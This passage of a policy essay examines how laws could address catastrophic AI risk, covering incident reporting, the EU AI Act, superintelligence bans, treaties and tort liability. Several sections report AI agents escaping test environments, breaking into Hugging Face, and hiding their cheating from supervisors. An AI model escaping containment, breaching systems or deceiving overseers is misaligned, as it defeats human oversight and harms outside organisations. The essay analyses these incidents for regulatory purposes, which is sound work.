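There are no reports that anyone died or was injured in these breaches, or that the damage came near $1 billion, so only the last form could apply. Whether it does is a close call. An agent that exploits a software flaw to reach the internet has certainly got around its developer's controls, but this isn't obviously deception. The argument would be stronger if the agent had also hidden its traffic or falsified its logs. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped during cybersecurity evaluations, so the company could say that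 it had designed the test to provoke hacking, although it had meant the hacking to stay inside the test environment. If the model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53 required no report either way.

If the escape did qualify, the company had 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, a company will have 72 hours to report such an incident to New York's new office and will also have to report it to Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that 72 hours is considerably shorter than California's deadline. In all three states, a company that finds a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

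Outsiders will struggle to find out whether either company filed a report. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Without a report, the state could still act against a company that had broken its own safety plan, for example by skipping a containment check it had promised.

New York's original law would have been easier to apply. Under the earlier New York State Senate text, a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request counted as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that category when they adopted California's wording. They could restore it without changing the rest of the law, and probably should, since an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of warning regulators need.

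#### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must send a first report to the Commission's AI Office within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. The five-day deadline appears to cover a break-in at another company.

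But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say the law therefore does not cover the companies' tests. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

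The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks a company is acting in the real world, even if its developers never planned to test it there. Developers must also assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, a duty that would have little effect if the Act didn't apply before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. The companies can answer that these duties fall on the "provider" of a model, and that a company becomes a provider only by putting the model on the market.

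The Commission seems to have the better argument if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale. Its case is much weaker for an experimental model that the company never meant to release. Timing may also be a problem, because the duties have applied since August 2025 but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face.

So far, the Commission has only asked for information. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, though a spokesperson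 told Bloomberg only that the Commission was assessing the replies. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), this would be the first enforcement test of the Act's rules for these models. If the exemption does cover such tests, Europe's most detailed rules on loss of control will apply only from release, by which time a model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

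### Whether to go beyond transparency

The best argument for requiring only transparency is that nobody yet knows what makes a frontier model safe. An official who had to approve each model would be guessing, and the approval might reassure the public more than it should. Disclosure and incident reports cost little, let outside researchers find mistakes, and produce the evidence that a stricter law would need. They also make it easier for small companies to compete. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, many people suspected that the company wanted a barrier against its competitors.

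Transparency is useful only if someone can act on the information disclosed. Under SB 53, a company could publish an honest assessment that its new model had a 5% chance of escaping human control, and then release the model. Customers might stay away and investors might sell their shares, but the state could not use SB 53 to stop the release. By the time anyone knew whether the assessment was right, it might be too late to pass a stronger law.

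Under a licensing law, a company would need permission before training or releasing a model. It would have to submit evidence that the model was safe, and an agency could refuse or attach conditions, as regulators do with medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a version in 2023 in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Licensing suits existential risk because the agency decides before harm occurs, and because the burden of proof falls on the company, which knows the most about its model.

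The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a drug regulator can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, but there is no similar trial for whether a model will resist shutdown in two years' time. Refusing licences too often could also greatly delay medical progress. An agency could avoid some of these problems by starting with conditions that inspectors can already check, such as secure weights, test environments that contain the model, and the company's ability to shut down every copy. A licence with those conditions would not prove that a model was safe, but it would have been directly relevant to the escapes of 2026.

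New York and Illinois already have a requirement that resembles licensing. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and officials cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

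Some lawmakers are looking for a middle position. One New York State Senate bill would have the state's AI office write regulations on catastrophic risk and update them yearly, and another would add outside verifiers. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This would let the government draw on private expertise without judging every model itself, but the auditors would still depend on developers for their income. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest when they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008, so a federal agency would need to check the auditors' work as well as their qualifications.

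## Bans, pauses and international agreements

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. Nobody could approve a superintelligent system under these bills, whereas a licensing agency can approve a model once the company has shown that it is safe enough. Both bills would also require each government to seek an international agreement, because a country that bans superintelligence is still in danger if someone builds it abroad.

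### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The second criterion comes close to describing existential risk, which no enacted state law does.

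The definition seems to have narrowed in the three weeks before that. The definition in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That wording would probably have banned AGI as well.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it early with minimal rules.

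After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of abilities like subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The power to destroy a superintelligence may be of little use, since a system able to disempower humanity could probably resist, so the department would have to act before a system became that capable.

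For that reason the bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence. They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. Accounts differ on what the bill does about them. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. If Roll Call is right, the bill could outlaw models that people already use.

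Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors cite the summer's escapes from test environments in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own. They point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and say none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which withheld Mythos.

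Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

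The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and ABC News judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his bill on September 8 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The details here come from ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version Sobel introduced has essentially the same definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

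That definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It does not mention the system's intelligence, which suits a security law because a court would not need to compare a machine with a human mind. But it might also cover a fairly narrow hacking system that could black out the power grid and evade the police.

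The draft separates what leads to superintelligence into three groups and treats each differently:

- **Resources**, mainly computing power. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who gets computing power, how much, and for what purpose if they know it.
- **Skills** in cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data.
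- **Accelerants**, above all automated AI research. Pursuing this intentionally would be a crime in itself.

Under the proposed British ban, anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $2 billion, compared with $1 million in California. The court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. Neither the benefits of the research nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The ban would also bind the Crown, including the British government and army, whereas the American state laws exempt lawful federal activity.

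Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The signatories came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former ministers and one a former head of the civil service. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

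The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government left open narrower measures against national security risks. It described its preferred approach in a written answer on September 28 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Existing regulators deal with most AI "at the point of use", while the AI Security Institute tests frontier models and shares what it learns with other countries. The answer does not mention a treaty. Regulating AI at the point of use works well for a medical chatbot, but it would come too late for a model that escaped during testing.

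The bill's second reading was scheduled for Friday, November 13. A bill like this usually gets no time for debate without government support, and a single MP can then block it by shouting "object". Like the American bill, it had not become law by early December.

### Whether present models would qualify

No current model clearly meets either definition of superintelligence, although whether one meets the American definition depends heavily on which people it is compared with. The best models already outperform an average adult on a wide range of written tasks. It is much harder to outperform the best specialist in every field and do physical work too.

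The precursors are another matter:

| Ability | Bill | Do present systems show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | US | Probably. Researchers have used a drug-design system to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons |
| Deceiving people | US | Yes. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating |
| Modifying its own functions | US | Arguably. Coding agents can rewrite the software that runs them |
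| Independently breaking into computer systems | UK | Yes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Independently obtaining money to buy resources | UK | Arguably. The draft sets no minimum sum |
| Independently developing dangerous technology | UK | Arguably. The list includes drones, and designing one is enough |
| Independently manipulating people into harmful acts, with little limit on the kind of act | UK | Unclear |

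The evidence on deception comes from Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

Under Sobel's draft, it would be legal for a model to have these skills, but a developer who made them materially better could face prosecution. A model that improves at programming generally also improves at finding security flaws, so almost any new frontier model might meet this test. The draft would then presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably. A careful company could therefore keep working, though its lawyers might advise it to move the work to another country.

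The ban on automated research would have a more immediate effect, because the leading companies reportedly believe they could be close to automating research. The draft makes it an offence to pursue such automation if the AI shapes the research and no person has approved the research direction before each major stage. A company might comply by having an engineer click "approve" every few hours, which would do little to reduce the danger.

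In Britain, the Home Secretary would define the precursors in regulations and would need Parliament's approval to add new skills or accelerants. An improvement would be "material" if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it so, and in a prosecution the jury would have to decide which experts to believe. In the United States, the new department would presumably decide. In both countries, many of the best-qualified experts work for the companies that the law would restrict.

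According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel has also backed an amendment that defines superintelligence by outcomes, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This kind of definition has a different problem, which is that nobody could be sure a system met all three conditions until it had done something terrible. A workable ban probably has to rely on precursors, even though that would also restrict much else.

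### Why a national ban needs foreign counterparts

Sobel's draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. A company could avoid it by moving its researchers and training runs abroad, and a superintelligence that escaped from a data centre there would be just as dangerous to people in the UK.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 1 and a catastrophe at −9, and whoever builds it has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. If its rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, so the government should hold back whenever *p* is above 10%. But if the rival is going to build anyway, the world faces the danger either way and holding back only lets the rival win, so even a government that put *p* at 50% would join the race.

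Fear of catastrophe can therefore make governments willing to keep a treaty but not to stop alone. The example assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, a country can lower the risk a little by staying out, but it may not want to rely on that reduction.

Supporters of a ban argue that no country would benefit from winning the race to superintelligence. A PoliticsHome article in support of Sobel's bill argues that a superintelligence would threaten whoever built it rather than serve as a weapon they could use. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building it and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. If they are right, *p* is close to 1 and racing makes no sense whatever the rival does, but some governments don't believe this, which stands in the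 way of an agreement.

Company leaders face the same problem. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The companies can't easily solve this problem among themselves, partly because of antitrust law.

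### What a treaty would contain

Sobel's draft lists what the British government should seek in a treaty: a ban, limits on precursors, verification, a way for more states to join, and measures to induce them to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely, while people keep using existing AI.

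The main clause sets limits on computation, which avoids arguments about what counts as superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022.

States would then have to put all large groups of AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fit in two servers. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Anyone trying to cheat would have to hide many such groups and make them work together.

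Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to know how many exist. This is easier because the industry is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Counting chips sold before the treaty would be harder because smugglers have already moved many of them across borders.

Inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips are doing, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the results matched the chips' records. If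 the developer had trained a secret model, some of those records would not match any declared training run. The method requires chips that the developer can't tamper with and that rival governments both trust.

As training becomes more efficient, a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what now takes 10²⁵, so the draft also prohibits research that would make training much more efficient or verification harder. Satellites cannot detect algorithms, so inspectors would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. In the United States, a ban on publishing mathematics would also be challenged in court.

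A state that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea from arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, but no state has ever asked for one, partly because an accusation can damage diplomatic relations. Sobel's draft adds a useful refinement to its domestic inspections by letting inspectors test a model without the company watching or keeping the detailed results, so the company couldn't train its next model to pass.

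Enforcement would start with economic measures. As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage or attack facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined. This is legally doubtful. A treaty does not bind a state that hasn't accepted it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which the United States and China can each veto. Such attacks would also be very dangerous, because some of the most likely targets would be in countries with nuclear weapons.

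Restricting trade is a safer way to get countries to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could similarly restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out of an AI agreement.

A treaty without any of these measures would be easy to sign but might be worse than no treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining.

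### Whether international law already requires regulation

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that, even without a new treaty, international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the threat of extinction.

Their argument combines two established ideas. The first is that human rights law requires states to protect life as well as not to take it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including ones from private companies, and that a state can violate it before anyone has died. The second is the precautionary principle, which addresses the objection that experts disagree. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against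 serious or irreversible environmental damage. Extinction is as serious and irreversible as damage can be, so the authors conclude that states can't wait for proof.

The argument from foreseeable harm is stronger than the argument from the precautionary principle. A government that knows hundreds of AI scientists have warned of extinction can hardly call the threat unforeseeable. But states developed the precautionary principle for the environment, and they still disagree about whether it binds them as customary law, the unwritten law based on what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Few governments have extended the principle to software.

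Even if the argument succeeds, it does not oblige governments to impose a ban. A duty to protect life is usually a duty to take reasonable care, and a government could claim to have met it by requiring safety plans and incident reports. The argument is also weakest in practice in China and the United States, the two countries where it matters most. China has signed the treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals bring complaints to the committee.

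A small country that feared superintelligence could campaign for an opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice, as the Pacific island state of Vanuatu did on climate change. The UN General Assembly requested the climate opinion in 2023, and in 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and must regulate private companies accordingly. A similar opinion on AI would not be binding, but national courts could cite it, and diplomats would find it harder to treat regulation as a favour to the rest of the world.

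### What governments and companies want

President Trump opposes international control of AI, and at the UN General Assembly on September 22 he again attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China by a lot. This leaves little room for a treaty, since a government that sees superintelligence as a real prize with little risk, and expects to win it, has less reason to stop.

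The Chinese government is more favourable to international rules in general. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, but its plans put as much weight on sharing the benefits of AI as on limiting its dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that an American president who wanted to discuss extinction risk would find a willing counterpart in China, though it is not a negotiating position and China has not publicly proposed a ban on superintelligence.

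President Xi visited Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more limited agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That seems a sensible place to start, because inspections would be useful under any later treaty, and neither side would have to give up anything it valued before it knew whether the inspections worked.

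Some companies are now asking for more oversight than Trump wants. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that in the same week, technology chief executives urged the UN to act. ABC News notes that Trump's resistance to oversight puts him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. A chief executive who calls for global rules while racing to build the next model may be sincere, since the race gives each company a reason to want limits on all of them. But the call also commits the company to little as long as nobody expects the UN to succeed.

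Two arguments against a ban are stronger than the hope of winning the AI race. First, if chip makers keep working during a pause, the first training run afterwards could be a much bigger leap than any before, so the pause may only postpone the danger. This is a reason to limit chips as well as training, as the institute's draft does. Second, enforcing a ban would give governments great power over computing, and a regime that controlled all the large data centres might keep the best AI for itself. Outside inspectors would help with this problem, but it has no simple solution.

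A permanent ban also gives up the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which might include curing most diseases. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. A temporary ban of this kind is easier to defend than the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill. It may also be easier to negotiate, because governments would not have to renounce the technology forever.

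### How long a treaty could take

Thirteen years ago, governments at the UN in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and states have not decided whether it will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

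Talks on superintelligence that began in 2027 and moved at this speed would reach the same stage in 2040. That is ten years before the median date for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but far too late for people who fear a loss of control in the next few years. Autonomous weapons should also have been an easier subject, because they already exist and can clearly kill.

Much of the delay comes from the forum's consensus rule, which lets one determined state hold up the rest. Campaigners against landmines left the same forum in 1996 and had a treaty ready for signature 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it still saved many lives because each country that gave up landmines made its own fields safer. But a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

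Great powers can reach agreement quickly when they are frightened. In the summer of 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments had been discussing a test ban for years, so the negotiators had drafts to work from and knew what each side would refuse. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

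## Liability and insurance when the harm could exceed any company's assets

Bans and treaties need governments to act first, but someone injured by an AI system can already sue the company behind it under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for wrongful harm to others. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what a company could pay, and it disappears in the case of extinction because no one would be left to sue.

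### How the threat of damages deters

Economists who study law, such as Steven Shavell in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), treat damages as a price. Suppose a company has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure lowers the company's expected damages from $5 million to $2.5 million, so the company buys it.

Now suppose the company has only $50 million to lose. The measure would save it $250,000 in expected damages, so it would not spend the $1 million. Shavell showed in *The judgment proof problem* (1986) that such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. In his example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium insuring against the loss of $70,000 that he doesn't have.

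An AI disaster could cause more harm than even a rich frontier developer could pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, damages of $10 million per life would come to $10 trillion. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. After human extinction, nobody could sue at all. The company's managers would also die, which gives them a reason to avoid extinction, but not to take everyone else's lives into account, and they may not believe in the risk.

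### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence requires proof that the developer took too little care, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects courts to interpret this narrowly. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. If OpenAI ran all the usual tests on a model and someone still got around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably win the lawsuit, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail.

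Strict liability would make OpenAI pay for harm it caused, however careful it had been. American courts already apply it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The usual test is whether an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon but expects courts to debate the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

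Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks it covers more than Weil suggests. A drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, and a jury could likewise decide that a developer should never have released a model. To make negligence easier to prove, he would let juries infer it when a model has clearly malfunctioned, much as they can when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

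Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence deters better when a company faces bankruptcy. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The first three columns below use his figures, and the others are derived from them. The negligence column assumes a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

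| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to company, strict liability | Expected cost to company, negligence | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The company chooses the basic programme under strict liability, because that costs it least. It chooses the advanced one under negligence, because that frees it from liability, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can do better. But the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, and the company won't buy it under either rule. Even if a court demanded it, the company would be better off staying with the basic programme and risking its $5 billion.

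### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems do. If a smaller accident showed that a system could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, beyond compensation, to reflect that larger risk.

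Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that loss among the participants would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil suggests diverting part of this money to an AI safety fund rather than giving it all to the plaintiffs.

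This example leaves out the chance of the smaller accident. If the trial had only a 1 in 2 chance of going wrong, the company could expect to pay just $1 billion for a $2 billion risk. Weil's full formula corrects for this:

punitive damages = N × (C₁ ÷ C₂) × (E₁ ÷ E₂)

N is the expected loss from disasters too large to compensate. C₁ is the plaintiff's actual loss, and C₂ is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. E₁ measures how far precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E₂ is the average of E₁ across all the compensable accidents the system might cause.

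To apply the formula to extinction, suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, a little below the official American values, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $8 billion. If the only related smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the company will expect to pay that $8 billion only if the award for the accident is 100 times as large, or $800 billion. The award doesn't depend on the damage the accident does, so an escape that cost its victim $1 million would lead to the same $800 billion award.

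### What the scheme needs from insurers and courts

Hardly any company could pay $800 billion. Even if investors valued a developer at $1 trillion, most of that value would depend on future profits, which the accident could wipe out. A developer with $20 billion to lose and a 1% chance of causing the accident would face an expected loss of $200 million, or 2.5% of the $8 billion in expected harm. The judgment-proof problem therefore affects the smaller "warning shot" accident as well as the catastrophe.

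In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests requiring developers to have insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. A fair premium for an $800 billion policy with a 1% chance of a claim is $8 billion, which equals the expected loss from extinction. The developer would pay this before anything went wrong. A developer that couldn't find a policy it could afford would have to find enough capital to insure itself or give up the project.

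Insurers don't have this much money either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that they could feasibly cover about $20 billion, one-fortieth of the award. That would be enough only if the smaller accident had a 40% chance of occurring. Weil says that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. The extinction example has 100,000 for every catastrophe, which is still too few.

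Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argues that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful each company is. If insurers can't, it may make companies less careful, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one and its insurer covers the damages.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of extinction. If the jury put it at 1 in 10 billion, the award would fall to $800 million, while at 1 in 100,000 it would rise to $80 trillion. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the closest thing yet to the accidents Weil has in mind. Hugging Face could presumably prove its own losses, but no expert witness could tell a jury with any confidence how likely the agents involved were to cause a catastrophe. Weil wants AI safety researchers to develop methods for estimating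 such probabilities.

### Objections to the proposal

A victim has to show that an AI system caused the harm. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Weil thinks most AI harms are easier to trace than climate damage because they come from a particular system, but he concedes that some causal chains are too long for liability. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous to stay ahead, nobody could successfully sue Meta. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder for a court to address, since there might be no injury to sue over.

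Weil answers doubts about courts' competence by arguing that every policy on AI risk involves an estimate of its size, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but regulators can often manage with a much rougher estimate. Incident reporting is worthwhile across a huge range of probabilities, whereas if a jury's estimate is off by a factor of ten, the award will be too.

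**Innovation.** A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit it creates. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software might help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can take such benefits into account. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let companies ignore the risks. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt victims by making insurance against injury much more expensive.

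American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls Weil's use of them unprecedented and warns that it might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages 145 times as large as the compensation, and said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change the malice rule, but he expects legislation to be more realistic. A statute would also warn companies in advance, but it can't override the Constitution, so the due process limit remains a serious obstacle.

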